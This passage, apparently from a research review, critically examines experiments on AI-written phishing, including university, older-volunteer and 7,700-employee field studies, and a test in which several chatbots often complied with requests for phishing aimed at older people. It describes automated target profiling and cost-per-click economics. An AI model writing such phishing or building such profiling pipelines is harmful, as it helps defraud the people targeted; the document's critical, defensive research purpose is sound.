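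The most detailed emails also produced fewer reports. Among participants who would not open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level to 28% at the highest. As a share of all responses, reports fell from about 25% to 16%. In the NCSC's case, employees' reports were the first sign that an attack had got through, so fewer reports could do harm beyond the additional clicks. But participants could choose only one action, and someone who investigated an email at work might report it afterwards.

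KSL's article also says that messages mentioning a coworker were 2.3 times more likely to get a click than messages from a generic organisation. This figure seems to come from an odds ratio of 2.29 in *Engineered Persuasion*, which compares emails with the highest and lowest levels of detail. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and when an outcome is common, an odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of the percentages. Here, the percentages for the two levels were 43.0% and 31.9%, a ratio of only about 1.35. Emails that mentioned a coworker did get more stated clicks than those from a department or organisation (47.3% compared with 31.0%), but they all had the highest level of detail, so the coworker's name may not have been the reason.

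Since GPT-4o wrote every email, the study measures the value of information rather than the uplift from AI. The participants supplied that information themselves, whereas a real attacker would first have to find out who was working with whom on what. A language model might help with that, but the survey did not test whether it does. The survey also included no legitimate emails, so nobody can calculate d′ from the results. More detail may have made phishing harder to tell from real work email, or participants may have been more willing to trust any email with their colleague's name in it.

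### Social media data and archived phishing

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) did include legitimate emails. The researchers had five language models write phishing emails using public Instagram posts, and compared them with real phishing emails from an archive run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Seventy people recruited online each rated three phishing emails of one kind and two legitimate emails for suspicion, on a scale of 1 to 5. The legitimate emails came from the archive of the energy company Enron.

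The group that saw AI-written phishing emails gave them an average suspicion rating of 2.75, compared with 3.11 for the honest emails. On average, they found the phishing slightly less suspicious, and in signal detection terms they had no useful ability to tell the two apart. The group that saw archived phishing gave it an average of 4.44, which was 1.61 points higher than their average for the honest emails.

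That is a large effect, but the comparison favours AI. Phishing often enters an archive because someone recognised and reported it, so the most convincing examples are likely to be missing. The AI-written emails also drew on personal information that most of the archived ones lacked. In a separate assessment scored by language models, 75–92% of the AI-written emails counted as personalised, compared with 8.6% of the archived ones. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to the social media context rather than the models' fluency. To measure uplift, it would have been better to compare the AI-written emails with those of a human fraudster who had the same Instagram posts.

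The raters were also not the people whose posts the models had used. A stranger can see that a message about someone's dance class is personal, but cannot know that the person gave up dancing last year. One participant in the Brigham Young study rejected a message for that reason. But a correct detail might affect the person it describes much more than a stranger, so the ratings could overestimate or underestimate the effect on real targets.

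### Stated intentions and unannounced tests

In an unannounced test, people receive a message during their ordinary day and researchers record what they do. None of the three recent studies did this, mostly for ethical reasons, because deceptive messages that name recipients' colleagues could harm the recipients and their workplaces.

Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* knew they were being tested, which could have made them more suspicious than they would be at work. But opening a link in a survey has no consequences, which could have made them more willing to say they would do it. These biases work in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. A survey also removes the influence of the habits in Vishwanath's model, because judging the message is the participant's only task.

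Surveys often exclude inattentive people as well. *Engineered Persuasion* removed six participants who failed an attention check and two who finished too quickly, and Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues excluded anyone who failed either of their checks. This is normal practice and usually improves the data, but in a phishing study it may remove some of the people most likely to click. *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study (2021)*, which examined 600 workers on two survey platforms, makes this objection in its title. Canfield and colleagues kept the 32 people who failed their checks and included attention in their analysis. They had to drop one check, an email asking participants to mark it as not phishing, because many found it suspicious.

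Two analyses provide some direct evidence on whether laboratory scores predict security outcomes on people's own computers. Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, gave the Kelly Harmon task to people who had agreed to have monitoring software on their home computers. Scores were related to how people described their own security habits, but not to whether their computers had malicious software or files, or had visited malicious websites. In the 2019 analysis of the same group, people whose confidence better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones were less likely to have malicious files. This result is more encouraging, but it concerns how well people judged their own accuracy rather than how much phishing they caught.

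The group had only 98 people, and malicious files can reach a computer without any phishing, so the lack of a relationship is weak evidence against the task. Hakim and colleagues found that phishing emails that had worked better in the real world also aroused less suspicion in their test, which gives some support to laboratory ratings of messages. Ratings may therefore be more useful for ranking messages than for predicting who will click or how often. But the ranking could change outside the laboratory if forewarned participants check personal details that a busy employee would accept.

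Unannounced tests avoid most of these problems, but a record of clicks doesn't show why people clicked. Someone who clicked out of habit and someone who read the message carefully and believed it are recorded in the same way, although only the second might have recognised the message as phishing if it had been written less well.

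## Two experiments by one team: recruited adults and older volunteers

Fred Heiding of Harvard University and Simon Lermen, an independent researcher, led two experiments that come closer to an unannounced test. Participants had signed up for research on email, not for a phishing test, and the researchers recorded what they clicked in their own inboxes rather than what they said they would click. The first experiment, on people recruited around universities, produced the 54% click rate that Microsoft and several news outlets have repeated. The second, on older volunteers, produced a rate of 11%.

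### One email each

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers on and around campuses and emails to university groups. Participants could take a $5 gift card or donate the money to charity. At sign-up, they gave their affiliation and main field of work. The researchers said they would use these details to send targeted marketing emails, but did not mention phishing or click tracking until afterwards. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates.

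The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups and sent each person one email. The paper gives the size of the human-expert group, and readers can calculate the other groups' sizes from the percentages it reports.

| Group | Email | Clicked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | One generic message, adapted from real spam | 3 of 26 (12%) | 4–29% |
| Human experts | One invitation to join a research project, written by the researchers for the whole group | 13 of 24 (54%) | 35–72% |
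| Fully automated | A separate email for each person, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet from a profile compiled by AI | 14 of 26 (54%) | 35–71% |
| AI with human help | The same, with corrections by the researchers | 14 of 25 (56%) | 37–73% |

For the two AI groups, an automated tool searched public sources and wrote a profile of each participant. The researchers judged 88% of the profiles accurate and useful. Another 8% described the right person but contained little of use, and 4% described the wrong person. The tool had help from the participants' sign-up answers, which a stranger would not have. However, anyone using a university's staff directory would have much the same information.

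The researchers asked participants why they had trusted or distrusted the email. About 40% of those in the AI groups gave its personal relevance as a reason for trust, compared with about 20% in the human-expert group and none in the control group. An unfamiliar sender was the most common reason for suspicion. The researchers categorized the answers together rather than independently, so the percentages are rough.

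The gap between 12% and 54% does not isolate the effect of AI, because the automated emails were also far more personal than the control email. The human-expert email reached 54% without AI and with only slight tailoring, based on the knowledge that everyone in the group had some connection to a university. In this experiment, the uplift from AI was therefore 42 percentage points for an attacker who would otherwise send generic spam, but about zero for one who could already write a good email for that audience.

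The control rate was 12%, though Heiding and colleagues had expected less than 5%. They wanted to measure how people responded, not how well filters worked, so they toned down the spam until mail services accepted it and dropped messages that filters blocked. The 12% therefore applies only to spam that gets through. No filter blocked any of the AI-written emails, so their advantage over ordinary spam could have been larger if measured per message sent.

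Some participants may never have seen their email. Only 60 of the 101 showed any activity after signing up, meaning that they clicked or claimed their gift card within a week. Of those 60, 44 clicked, a rate of 73%. This overstates the click rate among people who saw the email, because it includes everyone who clicked but leaves out anyone who read the email, ignored it and didn't claim the gift card.

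The team's 2023 study of 112 people, discussed above as evidence on marginal risk, found that GPT-4's emails did worse than those written by hand with the V-Triad. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) reported each click rate as a range, dividing by all participants for the lower figure and by only active participants for the upper one. Every email carried a footer saying that it was part of a study.

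### What groups of 25 can establish

The automated emails drew clicks from 14 of 26 people, so their true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%. They still clearly had a higher click rate than the control email, with a 95% interval for the difference of about 17 to 61 percentage points.

The ratio is much less certain. Microsoft and others describe the result as a 4.5-fold increase, but the interval runs from about 1.5 to 14 because only three people in the control group clicked. If two more had, the increase would have been 2.8-fold.

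Heiding and colleagues write that the automated emails performed on par with those of human experts. The observed rates were similar, but the interval for the difference extends about 26 percentage points in either direction. The AI emails could have been much better or much worse than the experts' emails, and this experiment would often have missed the difference.

The researchers chose the sample size to detect a large effect. With 25 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 54% and about 88%. It would need about 380 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting a difference between 54% and 64%. A sample that large is more feasible in a workplace test, such as the one on 7,700 university employees described in the next section.

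A formatting mistake makes the human benchmark even less reliable. In 11 of the 24 human-expert emails, the link mistakenly extended over the following 25 words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who received the email as intended. Heiding and colleagues suggest that the larger link was easier to notice, or that the mistake made the email seem more human. Some people may also have clicked the link by accident. The difference could easily be due to chance, but if it was not, the click rate for the experts' email would have been considerably lower than 54% without the mistake.

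The benchmark is also a single email. Another expert, or the same researchers on another day, might have written one that drew many more or far fewer clicks. Sending the same text to more people would not reveal that.

### Where AI saved money

The experiment gives better evidence that AI saves time. Two of the researchers did the work by hand for four targets and needed about 34 minutes per target, including 23 minutes for background research. The automated tool did it for about four cents. In the group with human help, the researchers changed the text of about half the emails, but three-quarters of those changes were minor, such as replacing a word or two.

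From these figures, Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable in large campaigns. In their model, the expected income from an email is

income = payoff × click rate × chance that a click leads to a payoff

They set the payoff at $136, an industry estimate. They found no credible phishing figure for the last term, so they used conversion rates from online marketing, with a middle value of 2.35%. An email with a 54% click rate then brings in about $1.72, whether AI or a human expert wrote it. In the model, AI and the human experts differ almost entirely in time, with an automated email taking one minute and a human one taking 30.

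The experts wrote one email for 24 people, but the published profits can be reproduced only by assuming that the attacker spends half an hour on every recipient. On that assumption, after subtracting the average US wage for the attacker's time, the human method loses $31 an hour and the automated one makes $66. If the half hour is divided among the 24 recipients, the human method makes about $48 an hour.

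Heiding and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a shared email works only when recipients have something in common. AI's cost advantage should therefore be largest when targets are varied and each needs a different pretext, and smaller when an attacker wants to reach everyone in one university department. Building the tool also takes an estimated 260 hours. For an attacker who could otherwise earn the world average wage, the researchers estimate that the tool breaks even at between about 2,800 and 46,000 targets, depending on how many clicks lead to money.

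### From "control group" to "human ones"

In October 2025, Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025* stated that AI-automated phishing emails had achieved click rates of 54%, compared with 12% for "standard attempts". The figures appear in a passage on how phishing changed over the past year. The passage does not mention that they come from an experiment on only 101 volunteers.

Microsoft gives no source for the two percentages. In the same paragraph, however, it says that AI could raise profits by up to 50 times, and the endnote for that claim cites the 2024 preprint. All three numbers match the preprint's, so the 54% almost certainly comes from there. It is not a rate for real attacks, although most readers would probably take it for one. Microsoft also left out the human experts' result, which was also 54%, so the gap between its two percentages looks like the effect of AI alone.

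Microsoft's *AI's double-edged influence* (2025), an infographic based on the report, makes the source of the 54% figure harder to trace. It presents the figure as a sign that threats are getting faster and cites no study. Its only endnote attributes all data to Microsoft's own incident response team unless otherwise stated.

News outlets then reported the figure as Microsoft's. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* compared AI with "conventional" phishing. PC Gamer went further and compared it with human phishing in its headline, *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often than human ones*. A person may well have written the spam behind the control email, but the human-expert email drew as many clicks as the automated ones.

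An employer who uses 54% as the chance that an employee clicks on an AI-written email assumes that the email gets past the filter, that staff behave like people who have just signed up for a university study, and that the attacker has found a suitable pretext. The experiment supports none of these assumptions for an ordinary workplace.

### Older volunteers

Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists on the second experiment, reported in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*. They recruited 108 older people through a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. The volunteers were unpaid and agreed to take part in a behavioural study on emails.

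Reuters (2025) describes how its reporters used chatbots to write several dozen phishing emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. Each volunteer received one to three of them. Anyone who clicked saw a page explaining the study, and nobody had to enter a password or bank details.

Twelve people clicked, or 11% of the volunteers, with a 95% interval of about 6–18%. Those 12 equal 4.5% of the 268 emails that Heiding and Lermen report sending. They call the 12 people "compromised", but the experiment measured only clicks, and some of them might have stopped when asked for money or personal details.

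Reuters reports that 5.8% of the millions of test emails sent by clients of Proofpoint, a cybersecurity company, duped employees. That is a share of emails, so the comparable figure for the older volunteers is 4.5%, not 11%. The volunteers clicked slightly less often per email than the employees, but the emails and circumstances differed too much to infer much about age.

Reuters notes that choosing the most persuasive emails may have raised the 11% figure, but other factors may have lowered it. Heiding and Lermen point out that people may be more careful than usual when they know they are in an email study and get several unfamiliar messages within a few days. Members of a computer club may also know more about online fraud than other people their age.

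One volunteer, an 85-year-old retired physician, clicked on an offer of discounts on groceries and household services. He told Reuters that he did not really need a discount and could not explain why he had clicked. Clicks like this fit Vishwanath's account of habit.

The experiment had no control group. It included no human-written emails or younger participants, so it cannot measure uplift from AI or the effect of age.

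### Why the clicks cannot rank the models

Heiding and Lermen also break down clicks by which model wrote the email. The five models' totals add up to 269 emails, one more than the overall figure, which makes no practical difference.

| Model | Clicks per emails sent | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 8 of 91 | 8.8% | 4.5–16.4% |
| Grok | 3 of 83 | 3.6% | 1.2–10.1% |
| Claude | 1 of 22 | 4.5% | 0.8–21.8% |
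| DeepSeek | 0 of 40 | 0% | 0–8.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0 of 33 | 0% | 0–10.4% |

These results don't show that ChatGPT's emails were harmless while Meta AI's were dangerous. ChatGPT's 33 emails got no clicks, but their true click rate could still be about 10%, which is higher than the rate observed for Meta AI. If ChatGPT's emails were exactly as effective as the average in this experiment, they would still have a 22% chance of getting no clicks.

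Sending more emails would not entirely solve the problem, because the reporters selected only nine texts for five models. Only two texts by Meta AI, two by Grok and one by Claude drew clicks. The texts used different pretexts, including a charity and a discount scheme, so a model's click rate may mostly reflect what its emails offered. Reuters says the experiment was not designed to compare the chatbots.

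The team's earlier test of AI as a filter has the same problem of small numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones, but with so few legitimate emails, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 18%. A filter with that rate would be unusable for a company. Results also varied widely between models. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of the AI-written emails that participants in the 2024 experiment had received, while Claude flagged all of them.

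### Refusals and clicks answer different questions

In a separate refusal test of six models, Heiding and Lermen found that several often complied with requests for phishing aimed at older people. The test counted any response containing phishing content as compliance, however unconvincing the content was.

The experiment with volunteers used only emails from requests that had succeeded, so its click rates don't measure how often a model refuses, as the refusal test did. DeepSeek was among the models that complied often, and none of its 40 emails drew a click. Claude was one of the two models least likely to help, and one of its 22 emails drew a click. These numbers are too small to show that the two measures are unrelated, but they illustrate that one cannot be used in place of the other.

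In a hypothetical comparison, model A refuses 95% of phishing requests, and 10% of recipients click on the emails it writes. Model B refuses only 5%, but 2% of recipients click on its emails. If each attacker makes only one request and sends any resulting email to one person, model A leads to 5 clicks per 1,000 requests and model B to 19. If attackers keep trying until they get an email, every 1,000 emails sent lead to 100 clicks with model A and 20 with model B.

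Which model is safer therefore depends on what attackers do after a refusal, which neither test measured. They might give up, try again, switch to another model or write the email by hand. An attacker who gets one usable text can also send it to thousands of people, and the refusal rate then has little effect on how many see it.

### Why 54% and 11% are not comparable

University volunteers clicked on AI-written phishing five times as often as older volunteers, but the two experiments differed in too many ways besides age to show that older people are harder to fool.

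| | University volunteers (2024) | Older volunteers (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Campuses and university email groups | A seniors' community and a computer club |
| What researchers told them | To expect targeted marketing emails | That it was a behavioural study on emails |
| Reward | $5 gift card or donation | None |
| AI-written emails | A different one for each person, from a profile | Nine set texts, shared among recipients |
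| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Five chatbots |
| Emails per person | One | One to three |
| Comparison group | Generic and human-written emails | None |

Older volunteers had up to three chances to click, so comparing their 11% with 54% understates the gap. The fairer comparison is 54% with 4.5% per email. Personalisation could explain much of that difference, and so could the setting, because an invitation to join a research project suits people who have just volunteered for research. The older volunteers' 11% is close to the university control group's 12%, but this does not show that the two groups were equally cautious, because they received different messages and the rates have different denominators.

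### Age and susceptibility

*Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* (2024) provides better evidence on age because it sent phishing to younger and older adults in the same way. Over 30 days, 182 people aged 18 to 90 received 60 simulated phishing emails in their personal inboxes, without knowing that these were part of the study. The researchers recorded whether they opened the emails, clicked on links and submitted information. Older participants were more susceptible, and they were also worse at telling phishing from safe email in the laboratory test described earlier.

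People who did worse in the laboratory also tended to be more susceptible at home. The correlation was −0.21, so laboratory scores accounted for only about 4% of the variation in behaviour at home. This is more encouraging for laboratory tests than Canfield and colleagues' results, but the scores would still be a poor predictor of whether a particular person will click.

The study also found that weaker working memory was associated with greater susceptibility at older ages, but only among carriers of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Only 46 participants carried the variant, and the statistical evidence for this pattern was much weaker than for the link between age and susceptibility, so the finding needs to be confirmed in a larger group.

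Earlier research is more mixed. *It's the deceiver and the receiver* (2018) notes that most studies up to then had found no effect of age, and that their frequent use of student samples made an age effect hard to detect. One often-cited study found that people aged 18 to 25 were the most susceptible. According to *Phishing suspiciousness in older and younger adults* (2017), experience with phishing and the internet, education and perceptions of financial risk largely explained that result. The study's participants came from an online work platform and were 30 years old on average, so its findings provide little evidence about people in their seventies.

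Differences in method seem to explain part of the disagreement. Earlier experiments that sent simulated phishing without telling participants consistently found that susceptibility increased with age, while some laboratory studies found the opposite. In one laboratory study, older people caught more phishing than younger people when they had to label each email as legitimate or not. A laboratory task reminds people to be suspicious, which may help older participants more. The older people in that study may also have been more inclined to distrust any email.

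Age probably increases the chance of clicking on a phishing email that arrives unannounced. Older people's losses to fraud also depend on how much money they have and how often criminals target them. These studies do not establish whether AI widens the gap between age groups, because they did not compare AI-written and human-written emails across ages.

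## A field experiment on 7,700 university employees

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test than the two on volunteers. It involved 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a technical university in Germany. A system built from language models searched the web for information about 3,310 of them and wrote each a personalised email. About one in ten clicked the link. The researchers conclude that personalisation by AI almost triples the click rate of generic phishing, but their own control groups suggest that it less than doubles the rate.

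### Who received which email

The university's security office regularly sends staff simulated phishing as part of its awareness training, and the researchers built their experiment into one of these exercises. The recipients included academics, administrators, technicians and student workers.

A web search found public information linked to 4,010 of the email addresses. It found nothing for the other 3,731, so the system could not personalise emails to them. About half of the employees at those addresses got a generic email written by a person, and the rest got one written by AI.

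The researchers randomly picked 100 of the 4,010 people to receive personalised emails written by hand. They split the rest into three roughly equal groups by the length of the profile the system had compiled. In each group, 200 people picked at random served as controls and received generic emails, while the others received automated personalised emails. The 600 controls make up less than a tenth of the participants, but they are the only people with public information who received generic emails.

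The emails also had different pretexts. The human-written generic email was a password reset for the university's file-sharing service, adapted from an earlier training exercise. The AI-written one asked staff to take a survey on internal communication. The personalised emails mostly concerned academic life, such as conferences, seminars and requests to collaborate. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the 100 emails by hand, and had five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write each email.

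The researchers ran openly available models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on their own hardware to produce the automated emails. The university's privacy rules required this, and the same setup suits an attacker who wants to avoid account monitoring.

### Testing staff who cannot opt out

The training was mandatory, and employees did not individually consent to the experiment and could not withdraw from it. Czybik and colleagues justify this by arguing that the university would have sent generic phishing emails anyway and that the personalised ones added little risk. They reviewed every email by hand and removed four as inappropriate. The data protection officers of both institutions approved the study, and the university's administration and its personnel council, an elected body that represents staff, approved the training.

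The researchers could not let participants withdraw without recording what each person had received and clicked. The personnel council insisted on anonymity so that nobody could face retaliation for clicking. The researchers put anonymity first, but they present this as one possible compromise rather than a recommended template.

The researchers' argument is stronger for the generic emails than for the personalised ones, because ordinary training did not involve compiling profiles of thousands of employees from the web. The researchers stored the profiles on secured servers and promised to delete them after the study, which limits the possible harm, but the employees were not asked for consent. Asking would have damaged the experiment, though, by telling them what to watch for.

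### Four click rates

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Clicks per delivered email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper calculates the first rate, 10.0%, as a share of emails sent, but the other three as shares of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, the first rate is 10.4%. The error makes AI look slightly less effective than it was.

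The researcher's emails drew 2.3 times as many clicks per delivered email as the automated ones, though both used the same kind of public information. Only 99 of the researcher's emails were delivered, so the 95% interval for their click rate is wide, at about 17% to 34%, but even the low end is well above the automated emails' 10.4%. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, automated and expert-written emails both reached 54%. Because one person wrote all the researcher's emails in this experiment, the result shows that a skilled writer could beat this system, but it doesn't show how a typical fraudster would have done.

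### Nearly triple, or nearly double

The claim that personalisation "almost triples" the click rate is based on a ratio of 2.74. The researchers divided the click rate for all personalised emails, including the 100 written by hand, by the rate for all generic emails. Without those 100 emails, the ratio is 2.6.

The larger problem is that the generic and personalised emails went to different kinds of employee. About 86% of the generic emails went to people with no public information, while every personalised email went to someone who had some. When sent the same generic emails, 5.9% of employees with public information clicked, compared with 3.6% of those without. Some of the addresses without public information may belong to people who rarely read their university email. About 17% of the generic emails to addresses without public information failed to arrive, compared with 9% among the controls.

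The controls allow a fairer comparison because the researchers drew them at random from the same groups as the people who received automated personalised emails.

| AI-personalised emails (10.4%) compared with | Clicks on generic emails | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generic emails | 144 of 3,653 (3.9%) | 2.6 | 6.4 percentage points |
| Generic emails to the controls | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.8 | 4.5 percentage points |
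| Only those written by AI | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 1.5 | 3.6 percentage points |
| Only those written by a person | 14 of 283 (4.9%) | 2.1 | 5.4 percentage points |

Personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8. The control emails drew only 32 clicks, so the 95% interval for that ratio is wide, from about 1.25 to 2.5. This supports a real increase but makes a near-tripling unlikely. For the comparison with the AI-written generic email alone, the interval runs from just under 1 to 2.4, so it is unclear whether AI-personalised emails get more clicks than generic AI-written ones.

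The university's own records also support this. Two generic campaigns in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% among academic staff and 7.0% among non-academic staff. The AI-personalised emails had click rates 1.5 to 2 times as high. The comparison is loose because the campaigns ran at different times, but the rate for the new password email may have been lower partly because staff had seen something very similar in training.

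Even the ratio of 1.8 combines the effect of personalisation with the effect of the email's topic. A conference invitation may attract academics more than a password reset does, whether or not it mentions their research. To isolate personalisation, the researchers would have needed to send some of the control group a generic conference invitation.

BIFOLD, the institute that led the study, has publicised two figures for the effect. The heading of its *AI Goes Phishing* gives three times, while the text below gives 2.4 times. The second figure matches 10.0% divided by 4.1%, the rate for the human-written generic email, and neither figure uses the controls.

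The same problem affects a similar experiment in Milan. In *Artificial Scams*, a master's thesis, Maroni (2026) found a substantially higher click rate for emails that an automated system had personalised than for a generic one. The students who received personalised emails had filled in a form circulated in cybersecurity and machine learning courses. The generic email went to engineering students whose addresses came from the university's IT department. Some of the difference in clicks could come from how the two groups were recruited.

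### Why the most visible people clicked least

In Braunschweig, people with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as the others, although one might expect a system with more information about someone to write a more convincing email.

| Length of profile | Clicks on AI-personalised emails | Clicks on generic emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
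| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |

For people with long profiles, personalisation made little measurable difference, although ten clicks are too few to rule out that it doubled their click rate.

Czybik and colleagues attribute this result to the emails themselves. They compared the words in the source material, the profiles and the finished messages, and found that longer profiles led to more paraphrasing and more drift from the person's actual interests. The system tended to include the facts in the email when a profile contained only two or three, but wrote something vaguer when it contained many.

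The evidence for this is thin. The typical share of a profile's words that reappeared in the email was 17% for long profiles and 18% for the other two groups. Some decline is to be expected anyway, because a short email can repeat only a small part of a long profile. In another comparison, 70% of emails based on long profiles had almost no overlap with the profile's most frequent words, compared with 65% for short profiles and 62% for medium ones. Differences this small seem unlikely to halve the click rate. The researchers analysed clicks only in aggregate, so they do not show whether people who received vaguer emails clicked less than others in the same group.

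Another possible explanation is that people with a large public presence are warier. Professors and heads of department receive many unsolicited invitations and may have learned to ignore them. If they were more cautious about all email, they should also have clicked less on the generic messages. They clicked on personalised emails about 0.5 times as often as the other two groups, and on generic ones about 0.9 times as often. That favours the researchers' account, but the 95% interval around 0.9 runs from roughly 0.4 to 1.9. Because this range includes 0.5, greater caution could still explain the entire drop. Their caution could also be specific to conference invitations, in which case a generic password-reset email would not reveal it.

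A study at another university gives some indirect support for caution. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation. Faculty and research staff opened more of them than the average employee, but of those who opened one, only 17% clicked, compared with 28% of people in student roles. Academics usually have fuller web pages than students, but the pretexts, which included a job offer, may have suited students better.

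Extra detail may also have made the emails less effective. In a master's thesis on a simulated campaign at a professional services firm, Brachten (2025) found that emails tailored to the organisation led more people to complete the requested action than emails tailored to the individual. Maroni found that an email needed the recipient's correct name to stay credible. The Braunschweig system sometimes combined information about people with similar names, and a longer profile leaves more room for such mistakes.

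Czybik and colleagues could have learned more by sending human-written emails to more people with long profiles. If those people had clicked often, vague AI writing would be the likelier cause. The 100 human-written emails went to people with all levels of public information, and the paper does not break down the results by level.

The researchers recommend that organisations limit unnecessary personal details online. Their data only weakly support this advice, because people with short profiles clicked most. Removing all the information would have left this system with nothing to work from, but universities need to publish names, roles and email addresses. Shortening a long staff page might achieve little, and could even give a system like this more focused facts.

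### Clicks per hour and per dollar

At seven minutes per email, the human writer could produce eight or nine emails an hour, which would get about two clicks. The automated system took 45 seconds per email on one graphics card, so it could produce 80 emails an hour and get about eight clicks, despite its lower click rate. An attacker could also rent ten graphics cards more easily than hire ten skilled writers.

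The researchers spent $20 on web searches and estimated $100 for renting the graphics card. The total of about $120 for 4,010 emails works out to $0.03 per email and $0.30 per click. The paper's introduction instead gives a budget of $150 for 3,310 emails, which would be about $0.45 per click. A human writer who got two clicks an hour would have to work for about 60 cents an hour to match $0.30 per click.

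These figures exclude the work of building the system, the attacker's sending infrastructure, the list of addresses, and anything that happens after a click.

An attacker with few potential victims might still prefer the human writer. At the observed rates, human-written emails to the 3,310 people who received automated ones would have produced about 800 clicks instead of 330. Writing them would have taken 386 hours, or nearly ten weeks of full-time work. An attacker might reasonably automate most of the campaign and write by hand only to the few people who control payments.

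The cheapest alternative is generic phishing, which costs almost nothing to write however many people receive it. At the control group's click rate, generic emails to the same 3,310 people would have produced about 177 clicks. Personalisation therefore added about 150 clicks for $99, or roughly $0.65 per extra click. That is still very cheap, but it is more than twice the average cost per click.

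Czybik and colleagues argue that automated spear phishing is attractive because one compromised account is often enough to get into an organisation. But an attacker who needs only one click benefits less from a higher click rate. If recipients act independently, the attacker must send about 28 personalised emails or 50 generic ones for a 95% chance of at least one click. Personalisation would help more if 50 identical emails were much easier to spot than 28 personalised ones.

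### A warning, small models and an open gate

A week before the first email, all staff received a notice about the phishing training. It told them to delete suspicious messages and not to click even if they thought a message was part of the exercise. BIFOLD says participants knew they were taking part in a study, but the paper describes only an announcement of training. The warning probably reduced clicks. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which people clicked more without a warning.

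The warning's effect on the ratio is harder to predict. As in the signal detection example, more convincing messages may increase wary recipients' mistakes by a larger factor than those of less wary recipients, so the warning could have both lowered the 10.4% click rate and raised the ratio of 1.8.

The small local models probably also kept the click rate down. When the researchers tried ChatGPT on a few people who had consented, it produced better profiles, but they did not measure whether those profiles would have led to more clicks. Brachten found no significant difference between GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so a stronger model may not always help. But both models already wrote well, and today's models are much better at finding and checking information about a person, which was the Braunschweig system's main weakness.

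The human writer's 24.2% is better read as a reference point for more advanced models than as the upper bound Czybik and colleagues take it to be. A model that matched a good investigator's effort on each person could do better than one researcher did in seven minutes.

The exemption from filtering, by contrast, could have inflated the click rate. The university put the sending server on its spam filter's list of trusted senders, so the filter could not block emails that it might have blocked in a real attack. In a separate test, however, the university's commercial spam filter and threat management system flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails. If that result held for a real campaign, the exemption would have barely changed the click rate.

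A new campaign that gets past one organisation's defences may fail at another's. At Bethany and colleagues' university, the automatic defences missed only around 5% of phishing attempts over 60 days, but those attempts were ordinary attacks, many of which probably reused links or senders that the filters already knew. When a research team ran a test at three companies in Central Europe, Gmail put the team's trial messages in the junk folder, and Google blocked the team's fake login page until they reported it as harmless.

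The Braunschweig result still weakens the argument that filters should be the main defence. The emails contained no malware, and their wording gave the filter few signs of phishing. The researchers note that the reused sender names would have been a reliable signal once someone had recognised the campaign, so a filter might have stopped later emails.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that click rates are likely to be higher elsewhere. That is plausible for similar employees who have had no training or warning and whose filters let the emails through. The system would have less information to use in a workplace where few employees have public profiles, and even at this university it found nothing on almost half of the staff.

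### Earlier large tests of generic AI phishing

In Braunschweig, the generic email written by AI had a click rate of 3.7% and the one written by a human 4.1%, so there is no sign that AI helped when it could not personalise the message. This is weak evidence on its own because the two emails used different pretexts, but Bethany and colleagues had already run a better-controlled test at a large US university.

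The researchers gave GPT-4 and a communications professional the same three briefs. They then lightly edited the professional's drafts to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalisation. They sent one email to each of 9,129 employees, bypassing the filters. The emails posed as internal messages, like those an attacker could send from a colleague's compromised account.

| Pretext | Clicked, GPT-4 | Clicked, professional |
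|---|---|---|
| A supervisor asks about professional development | 21.3% | 21.7% |
| The university offers glasses for a solar eclipse | 10.3% | 6.7% |
| An unknown colleague offers a remote job | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| All emails | 12.2% | 10.9% |

These rates are percentages of all recipients. The 95% interval for the overall difference runs from about zero to 2.5 percentage points in GPT-4's favour. The eclipse email accounts for all of that difference, since the click rate for the other two pretexts combined was 13% for both writers. Everyone who was sent GPT-4's eclipse email received the same text, so GPT-4 may just have written one good email about eclipse glasses.

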